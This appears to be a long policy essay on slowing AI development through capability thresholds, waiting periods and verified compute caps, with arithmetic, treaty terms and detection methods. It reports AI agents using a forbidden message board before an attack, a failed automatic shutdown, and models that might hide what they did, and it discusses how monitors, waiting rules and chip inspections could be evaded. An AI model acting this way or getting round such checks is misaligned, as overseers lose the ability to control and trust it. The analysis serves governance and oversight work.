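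Reading a model's chain of thought can help too, unless the model can control what it writes there. OpenAI tests this by giving models instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters, across more than 13,000 tasks. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in only 0.3% of cases when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. A model that cannot follow such simple instructions would probably struggle to disguise a plan. But 机器之心 reports that the later Claude Mythos 5.1 controls its reasoning better than earlier models, and that the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has become somewhat harder to read. Anyone relying on this check should therefore repeat it for every new model.

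### How to set a threshold

The first step is to choose the measures. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes criteria for limits on research computing that also suit a capability limit. The limit should substantially slow progress when it applies, remain effective when companies rearrange their work to avoid it, and be simple enough for reasonable experts to agree on what it covers. Westover and Sheffield would rather restrict something harmless than miss something dangerous, which suggests using several measures and stopping a model that exceeds the limit on any one of them. Kaplan likewise proposes to keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Total training compute would be a poor substitute for these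 measures, since most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

The threshold then needs a margin for error, which past models can help estimate. OpenAI gained 22 points on Anthropic's index between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss. If overseers decided that no model should score above 200, and later training could add 22 points, developers would have to stop improving their base models once the first finished version scored about 178. Claude Fable 5.2, which is already on sale, scores 179.4. Future gains could be larger than past ones, so this margin might be too small.

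Developers and overseers should agree on the required safeguards before any model reaches the threshold, while nobody yet knows whose product a strict standard would delay. They might require that a company's monitors catch at least 990 of 1,000 acts of sabotage that outside testers hide in a model's ordinary work, and that staff can stop every running copy within ten minutes. OpenAI would have failed the shutdown requirement in September, when its automatic shutdown did not work. A requirement for "better monitoring" would be too vague, because a company could always claim to have met it.

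Somebody other than the developer should then decide whether the safeguards pass. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to accepting embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. With access alone, evaluators could report a violation but not prevent one. Prevention would require a rule that developers cannot train past the threshold without approval from the evaluators or a regulator, and that no reply counts as a refusal. The rule would also have to cover models in internal use. Anthropic's best internal model scores 6.9 points higher than any model it sells, so a check at release would come too late.

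Evaluators should keep watching for signs that a company is gaming the measure. One sign is a loss that stops falling while the company's models keep getting better at real work. Others include an unexplained change to the end of pretraining or to the way a model divides text into tokens, a sharp rise in the share of compute going to reinforcement learning, and a series of models that all finish just short of the limit. Kaplan warns that a company could move ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning stage, where a limit on pretraining would not count it. Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, so the evaluators would need to see the training records and rerun the measurements themselves.

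## Limiting how fast AI may build better AI

A capability limit works only if testers can measure each model before a better one replaces it. A limit on the speed of development is meant to give them time to do so. Suppose testers need two months to decide whether a model is safe to use for AI research. If its developer finishes a new generation every four months, the testers have enough time. If AI help shortens that to one month, two more generations will exist by the time they finish testing the first, and either may exceed the agreed capability limit.

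An older talk posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic*, explains why the pace might change so much. The presenter guessed that about half of recent AI progress came from better software, such as training methods and data, and the rest from more compute. AI that could do all AI research might make software progress ten times as fast, perhaps while AI was gaining extremely dangerous abilities. Progress could be slower because good ideas may become harder to find, experiments use a lot of compute, and developers may have to retrain each new model from scratch. The presenter thought none of these obstacles was decisive.

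### How much AI already speeds up research

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's investigators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark results, training compute, headcount and AI use.

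METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's capability index, the main measurement, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

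METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

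Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because the evidence could help other developers move faster. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which a forecaster would most want to see. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capability and safety work. The reason for the redactions is plausible, but any company could use it to withhold the figures that a speed limit depends on.

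Even people with access can disagree about whether a company has crossed a line. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. In the private version of the same report, it called a factor above two plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration. A rule triggered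 by the company's own judgment could therefore take effect months later than one triggered by an outsider's.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own research, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, October 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organizational investment. Yet in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, November 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). The lab's research may have changed within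 weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using a looser standard. A measured index is better evidence than a remark in an interview, but the October figures no longer justify much confidence that AI is making little difference to DeepMind's research.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, directly tested the part of research that involves choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. For eight open-ended AI research tasks, people and models described the experiments they wanted, and the same coding agent ran them. Each attempt could use 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip. They recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline. A model counted as twice as efficient if it took 20 hours to reach a score that the expert needed 40 hours to reach.

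Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The efficiency of the best models had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, but their final scores had doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Newer models therefore reach a good result much sooner, but their best results are improving no faster than before. The tasks gave quick, clear feedback, and someone else had already chosen the problem, so the experiment does not show how well AI would run a whole research program.

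### The forecasts for 2027

METR's estimate persuaded some forecasters to expect full automation of AI research much sooner. On November 10, the AI Futures Project, best known for its "AI 2027" scenario, published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The forecasters all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. They define that milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without its AI ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given only a 50% chance of it before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

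They calculate from METR's figures that AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which puts it five months ahead of their scenario. But this estimate is at least as uncertain as METR's assessment, which covered one company and mostly tasks with clear answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds the forecasts alarming but accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear. Anyone designing a speed limit still has to take the early dates seriously, because if they are right, a law that takes two years to pass would come too late.

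### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei intends his proposed speed limit to let AI companies keep using models for ordinary jobs, such as writing code to filter data, as they have for years. At the other extreme, an AI might build its successor, which would build another, without humans intervening or understanding the process. He calls this "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and thinks no company should attempt it.

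He proposes a waiting period to draw a line between the two. According to the passage Lifland quotes, a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not be used to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could later lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It applies after the company trains any model that "advances the frontier" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and the recommended period to pressure on AI companies to keep pace with rivals and satisfy investors.

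Fourteen days is short compared with the time companies have needed to notice problems. OpenAI's staff first saw agents using a forbidden message board about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its own incidents. People looking for problems might have found them faster, but a waiting period is useful only if people spend it looking. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90, because more capable models may have faults that appear only in large groups of agents or during long tasks.

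The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wants the clock to start only when the company releases the model to the public. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarizes his argument that using a model to build its successor is riskier than selling access to it, so a company that doesn't trust its safeguards enough for a release shouldn't use the model for research either. The rule would also keep companies from getting far ahead in private. But it rewards quick releases. Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and under Patel's rule that pause would also delay its research.

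### How much time a wait would buy

If a company takes about 120 days to produce each generation and does nothing during the wait, a 14-day wait makes the cycle about 12% longer, a 60-day wait 50% longer and a 90-day wait 75% longer.

In practice, researchers would keep working with the previous model. Suppose research goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one. During a wait of *w* days, the company does as much work as it would have done in *w*/*s* days with the new model, so it loses only the difference:

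days lost = *w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

The table applies this to a 120-day cycle.

| Wait | All work stops | Work continues; new model is 20% faster | Work continues; new model is twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 14 days (12%) | 2 days (2%) | 7 days (6%) |
| 60 days | 60 days (50%) | 10 days (8%) | 30 days (25%) |
| 90 days | 90 days (75%) | 15 days (13%) | 45 days (38%) |

The wait therefore has little effect when each model is only slightly better than the last, and much more when improvements are large. It also matters more as development speeds up, because its length stays fixed while the development cycle gets shorter. Amodei calls it "a control rod" for this kind of runaway acceleration.

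More detailed models produce similar estimates. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock (2026) find in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result does not independently confirm Lifland's.

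Amodei has argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that these waits would gain less time than that. A much longer wait might come closer to that, and the AI Futures Project has suggested letting only models at least nine months old help with AI research. Another option is to cap the share of its compute that a company uses for capability research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a wait has more effect later.

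### Why a six-week training delay may save only days

Separately, Anthropic postponed pretraining from November to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that "a six-week delay is very substantial in a race" between American companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

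The estimate is so small because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff and its existing models can keep looking for better training methods, and the January run can use whatever they find by then. Those improvements make up for most of the six weeks lost. A waiting period, by contrast, keeps the best available AI out of the research.

Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. Anthropic could lose customers or its lead over a rival in six weeks, even if the postponement barely delays dangerous AI. The estimate also leaves out how Anthropic uses the time. According to Constantin, the company has moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. Its staff have also repaired over 18,000 security flaws in the company's own systems. That work could prevent a theft or an escape without delaying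 any capability. Amodei says no incident prompted the postponement and that Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

### Getting around the wait

A company could comply with a waiting period and still weaken its effect. If it finishes one model every four months and waits 60 days before using each for research, the newest model it can use is between 60 and 180 days old. If it runs two projects in parallel and finishes a model every two months, the range falls to between 60 and 120 days. It could also keep improving the software around an older model, or let that model use more compute on each problem.

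Companies could also avoid a mandatory wait by using smaller models. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) examine a California bill introduced on December 8. From April 2027, it would impose a wait of unspecified length, but only for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. They think training methods are probably improving fast enough that a new model below that threshold could outperform the larger, older models allowed under a wait of several months. They also worry that frontier companies could leave the research to startups, which could use the newest models without waiting, and then get the results back.

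Much of the rest depends on what counts as "use". The bill sensibly covers a model's output as well as the model itself. Otherwise, a company could have a waiting model write training data or invent a new method, then give the result to an older model. Safety testing is harder to separate from use, because testers have to give a model research problems to find out whether it is dangerously good at AI research, and some of its solutions may be worth keeping.

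annawang's version is easier to check. Before the wait begins, the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact weights. Changing even one weight would almost certainly change the fingerprint, so the developer could not file an early version and later substitute a better one. Further training would not count as use, because forbidding it would discourage developers from submitting early versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named version early to deal with a specific incident.

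The table matches some likely evasions with wording that might prevent them and signs an inspector could look for.

| Evasion | Possible wording | Signs to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Many small upgrades, none "significantly" better than the last | Compare each model with the last one that completed its wait | Scores that creep upward with no new filing |
| Swapping in a later version | Start a new wait for every changed version | A fingerprint that does not match the filing |
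| Passing a waiting model's ideas to an older or smaller model | Cover outputs as well as the model | Sudden gains in a small model; large stores of the waiting model's text |
| Research labeled as safety testing | Agree on the tests beforehand | Far more testing than earlier models needed; test results in training code |
| Research done by another company | Cover any work the developer pays for or later adopts | Unusual contracts; new methods that arrive from outside |

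Inspectors would need records of what the company's chips were doing. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job with its chip-hours, user, model and purpose. An inspector could add up the logged hours, compare the total with the hours the company's chips could have run, and ask about any gap. The inspector could also pick jobs at random and read them. An embedded evaluator could make these checks during the wait.

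Dean and Larsen warn that a company determined to cheat could get around basic logs, but think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. That may be accurate enough for a cap on research compute, but a waiting period needs more accuracy. On the 100,000-chip cluster described earlier, 6% of the chips could run roughly 600 to 6,000 copies of a model like those of early 2025, or at most about 60 if the model reasoned at length. Even a few dozen copies of a much better researcher might be enough to make the wait pointless, so inspectors would also have to question the people who would know about any cheating, including the engineers who start the jobs.

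## Capping computing power and checking the cap

Outsiders cannot check a capability limit or a waiting period without the company's cooperation. Compute is easier to limit from outside because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which a government can count, withhold or switch off. A new algorithm is harder to control because an engineer can carry it out of the building on a memory stick.

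Few companies can supply these chips, which are usually graphics processing units (GPUs). Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors. ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. Large clusters of chips are also hard to hide. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which researchers use as a standard unit of computing capacity, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment visible to satellites.

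### The terms of MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI has drafted a full treaty based on this idea. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. An Executive Council, initially made up of only those two countries, would supervise a technical body that coordinates the checks.

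The size of a training run determines what its developer must do:

| Training compute | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | None |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Submit all code and data beforehand; get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site; use only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

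The technical body could exempt activities it considers safe, such as training for self-driving cars or medical technology. The rest of the agreement works as follows:

1. Within 120 days, each country brings every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s into a declared site that inspectors can visit. It updates its register of these chips at least every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving any.
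2. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. A factory that they cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. Countries outside the agreement would normally get no chips.
3. At the declared sites, inspectors check that nobody is using the chips for prohibited training. If the checks cannot give enough assurance, the owner must power the chips off.
4. Each country bans or monitors research that would make general-purpose AI more capable, make it cheaper to train, spread training over unmonitored sites, or improve AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, continues.
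5. If there is credible evidence of a hidden site, the Council can order a challenge inspection. The country must let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.
6. A country that another member accuses of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council can then demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member may sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment, but it must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping.
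7. A country that wants to leave gives 12 months' notice and hands over or disables its clusters before it goes.

These ceilings are very low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released before the draft, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but capability is too hard to predict before training. They set the cap below the level they consider dangerous to allow for improvements in algorithms, and they call their numbers best guesses.

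Requiring a consensus of the Council for every challenge inspection is a serious weakness, because the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would alarm the other country, which would also have its own intelligence services, but the inspectors still could not enter the building.

### What existing proposals neglect

Koopmanschap and Barten divide checking a cap into three tasks: preventing anyone from acquiring new chips without oversight, detecting chips outside the control regime, and preventing escape from the regime. By "escape" they mean that the owner of a monitored site breaks the rules, not that an AI gets out.

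A comparison of eight proposals, including MIRI's and Aguirre's, found that they focus mostly on monitored sites. Two of the eight, Aguirre's and one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, set specific compute caps but list no method of finding hidden chips. Only two include efforts to detect illegal chip sales. Only MIRI's agreement considers, as an option, stopping countries outside the regime from renting chips inside it. None of the eight assesses whether its checks would still work if a dangerous model needed far fewer chips.

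### Keeping track of new chips

Tracking new chips is the easiest task while only a handful of plants make them. If inspectors lost track of the chips, governments could halt production at those plants. But China's own chip industry is growing, so an agreement would have to cover Chinese factories too.

Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Some of those are probably in China. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s there. Monitoring every new chip would not remove this danger, which depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

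A developer can also rent chips without importing them. Futurism's *Manchurian Moves*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, describes Chinese engineers flying to countries such as Malaysia to use data centers full of American chips. Governments could require licenses for renting chips as well as for exporting them.

Such a rule would limit who may use the chips, not how large a model anyone may train, so it would not be a compute cap. It might also encourage China to build more of its own chips, which would make a later agreement harder to verify. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would monitor a declared site regardless of who rented it.

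### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding data centers to be the first task to become impossible, because small ones look like ordinary buildings. Satellites can reliably find sites with about 10,000 H100s or more. In a test, one automated classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A site with around 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment similar to that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter container.

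Electricity records have similar limits. Data centers draw power steadily day and night, unlike most offices, but cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough to inspect one by one. To find one that draws only 100 kilowatts, inspectors would have to pick out the right building among millions of commercial customers.

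The size of the cap determines how small a site inspectors have to find. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 does about 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second in training, so *N* of them need this long to reach a cap of *C* FLOP:

days = *C* / (*N* × 10<sup>15</sup> × 86,400)

| Hidden H100s | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
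| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 4 months | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 4 months |

MIRI's cap is therefore safer than Aguirre's if everyone obeys it, but much harder to police. A site with 1,000 H100s, which satellites would probably miss, could exceed MIRI's cap in 12 days. Exceeding Aguirre's cap within four months would take 100,000 H100s. MIRI expects that registering 16-chip clusters will take until the second year, which suggests that the treaty's 120-day deadline is too optimistic.

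These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the largest would be difficult to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) reports that nobody had seriously investigated whether inspectors could detect data centers under the sea.

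A developer could also split a training run among many small sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated this. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of this and five related papers, less than $4 billion of hardware in sites too small to require monitoring could train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A government or a large company could afford that. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that splitting up a run also makes it harder to shut down.

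Human sources may offer the best chance of finding such a project. Someone has to buy the chips, install the cooling and write the training code, and any of those people might talk. MIRI's draft would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. It would also have American and Chinese officials interview researchers. Relying on human sources works less well against a small, loyal team, and it will become less useful as AI takes over more of the research.

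### Checking what declared chips are doing

Inspectors at a declared site have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). Training usually requires chips to exchange much more data than inference does, so one proposed check is to connect the chips with cables too slow for training. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes how newer training methods threaten this check by reducing the data chips need to exchange.

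Reinforcement learning is an even bigger problem, because it is mostly running the model on tasks and scoring the results. The Alignment Forum post *can governments quickly and cheaply slow ai training* gives the example of a developer that uses 95% of its compute, all under inspection, to have a model attempt tasks. A secret site with the other 5% uses the results to update the weights. Every inspected chip would be doing inference, and the model would still improve. Inspectors therefore need to know what the inference is for and where its output goes.

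MIRI summarizes three methods that could help. The first recognizes training from a chip's power and memory use, without reading the data. The second records an encrypted fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a site, so that inspectors can later check whether the owner described the traffic truthfully. The third reruns a declared job and compares the results. Small differences between the two runs could hide a secret message, but one of the papers showed that inspectors can reproduce a model's output exactly if they know how the owner set up the hardware and software.

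Chips could do some of this by reporting their location or refusing to work without a current license. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms secure enough to use against a capable state would take two to five years to develop. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, similarly concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. On either timeline, verification would come too late if AI automates AI research in 2027.

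An earlier agreement would have to rely on human inspectors. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working alongside a company's staff could make a secret training run extremely difficult. The inspectors could question employees, examine the hardware and have AI agents search the company's records. Using the company's own agents for the search would be risky because a model might have reason to conceal what it or its developer had done.

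The table compares the main methods. Its last column matters politically, because a country may refuse a check that exposes too much.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | What it reveals to inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Chips with honest owners; claims that other records contradict | Anything the owner leaves out | Where a country keeps its computing power, perhaps including military sites |
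| Chip counts and sales records | Chips that disappear between the factory and a declared site | The location of smuggled chips | Companies' purchases and customers |
| Satellite images | Sites with about 10,000 H100s or more | Small or disguised sites; what the chips are doing | Only the outside of a site |
| Power data | Large, steady loads | Small sites; sites with their own generators | Customers' electricity use |
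| On-chip mechanisms | Chips that move or run prohibited work | Older chips; chips whose owner has defeated the mechanism | Location and type of work |
| Reruns of declared jobs | False accounts of what the chips did | Jobs that nobody declared | Possibly code, models and user data |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects with many staff | Small, loyal teams | Trade secrets and researchers' work histories |

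### How a fixed cap weakens

A fixed cap on compute weakens over time even if nobody cheats, because developers learn to get more from the same compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every *h* months, then after *t* months the cap allows as much ability as a cap 2<sup>*t*/*h*</sup> times higher would have allowed at the start.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3). At that rate, a fixed cap allows about seven times as much effective compute after two years. The estimate comes from models released between 2012 and 2023, so it leaves out recent gains from post-training. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of overall progress that range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Ho and colleagues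 compared individual models and found a median of about 10-fold a year, but they had few data points and consider the method quite unreliable.

Faster progress also makes smaller clusters dangerous. The table shows how far MIRI's 16-chip limit would have to fall after two years to give the same protection.

| Estimate | Effective compute under a fixed cap after two years | New limit on unmonitored clusters |
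|---|---|---|
| Halves every 14.3 months | 3 times | 5 H100s |
| Halves every 8.4 months | 7 times | 2 H100s |
| Halves every 4.5 months | 40 times | Less than half an H100 |
| Falls 10-fold a year | 100 times | A sixth of an H100 |
| Falls 60-fold a year | 3,600 times | Less than a hundredth of an H100 |

In the last three rows, inspectors would have to monitor individual chips, and eventually home computers. This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as compute.

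A strict cap might itself slow progress in algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many measured gains in efficiency came from using more compute, because some methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Two such methods may account for most of the progress from 2017 to 2023. If so, capping training runs at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would keep developers from getting the full benefit of similar methods. But AI is now speeding up the search for better algorithms, which the historical figures do not reflect.

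Distillation also weakens a cap, because MIRI's definitions do not count the compute used to train a teacher model. A model trained with just under 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could therefore learn from one that took a hundred times more. Inspectors would see the training data and could refuse approval, but nobody would check at a hidden site.

Open-weight models make delay especially risky, because a training cap cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Barnett notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on just a few, and that the weights of the leading open models total about 1 terabyte. The largest cluster that MIRI would leave unmonitored has 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to hold them. An escaped superintelligence of similar size could run on such unmonitored clusters. Barnett also points out that even if a developer agreed to delete a dangerous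 model, nobody yet knows how to verify that every copy is gone.

### Intrusion on research and harm to useful AI

MIRI's draft would stop scientists from publishing or teaching prohibited research, and officials would track where some of them worked. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that without restrictions governments would have to choose between monitoring home computers and abandoning the cap. A single discovery could also make the cap obsolete without warning. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

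Scher and colleagues expect the research restrictions to affect relatively few people, since the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers and perhaps only hundreds are critical to frontier work. But the technical body could widen the definition of prohibited research, and tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI. They also admit that a few people working on a different approach with ordinary computers would be hard to detect.

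They answer the objection that these powers could help authoritarian governments by arguing that an unrestricted race is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This is a good argument against having no limits, but it is less persuasive against a narrower agreement that monitors large data centers and leaves researchers alone. Such an agreement would, however, stop being effective sooner.

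The other main objection is that a cap would deprive people of useful AI. Scher and colleagues accept that the world would give up some benefits, but they would let people keep using existing models and developing specialized ones, because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. That assumption is now doubtful, since METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to help from AI. By the draft's reasoning, governments would now have to monitor how people use the most capable models, or withdraw them, so members of the agreement would give up more today than when MIRI wrote it.

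## Leaving enough time to answer a secret breakout

A limit between rivals holds only if each can detect the other's defection early enough to respond. For a secret AI project, the time between its discovery and its success must be longer than the response takes. The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal worked from the same rule, and the limits they set show how a treaty can give the parties more time to respond.

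### How the Iran deal bought a year

Engineers measure the effort of enriching uranium in separative work units. Making 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium takes about 4,800 units from natural uranium, but only about 1,400 from uranium already enriched to 3.5%, because the first few percent take most of the work. Iran's basic centrifuge did roughly 0.9 units a year. Before the deal, Iran was running about 10,000 of them and had tonnes of low-enriched uranium, so it needed about two months:

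1,400 / (10,000 × 0.9) = 0.16 years

The deal limited Iran to 5,060 working centrifuges for ten years. For fifteen years, Iran could also keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium gas, enriched to at most 3.67%. That is about a quarter of what one bomb requires, so Iran would have had to start mostly from natural uranium:

4,800 / (5,060 × 0.9) = 1.05 years

The 300 kilograms would have shortened this to about ten months, though rearranging the machines for higher enrichment would have added back some time. Neither limit was enough alone. By the same arithmetic, cutting only the centrifuges would have left Iran about four months from having enough uranium for a bomb, and cutting only the stockpile would have left it about six months away.

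The International Atomic Energy Agency sets its "timeliness goals" by how quickly a state could turn each material into a weapon. It aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium within a month, plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and low-enriched uranium within a year. Under the stricter Iran deal, inspectors could visit the main enrichment plant daily, and Iran could delay a disputed visit to another site for at most 24 days. Even that delay would have left about eleven months for diplomacy, sanctions or force.

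The United States withdrew in May 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then exceeded them one by one. By April 2021 it had cut back inspections and was enriching uranium to 60%. In early 2023 a senior American official put the breakout time at about twelve days. Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment sites in June 2025, and afterward inspectors could not confirm the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%.

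Iran's breakout time stayed near a year as long as Iran obeyed the limits. Under an AI agreement, breakout time might shrink even while everyone complies, because chips can still accumulate.

### Gan's model of a shrinking window

Gan, an economist, models a leading country and a follower that both agree to pause frontier AI but continue safety research. The model's capability scale starts at AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends at AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader moves along it at this rate:

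speed of progress = research productivity × √(compute used for research)

Productivity rises as the AI improves. Compute doubles every six months, so the square root doubles every year. The follower has two sources of progress:

follower's speed = own research + *δ* × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is diffusion, meaning ideas that reach the follower from the leader. It closes a fraction *δ* of the gap each month, about 10.6% in the main example, and supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first. If the leader halts, the gap narrows and there is less left to learn from it. With an initial gap *G* and the follower's own research at a constant speed *a*, the follower draws level after:

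catch-up time = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*

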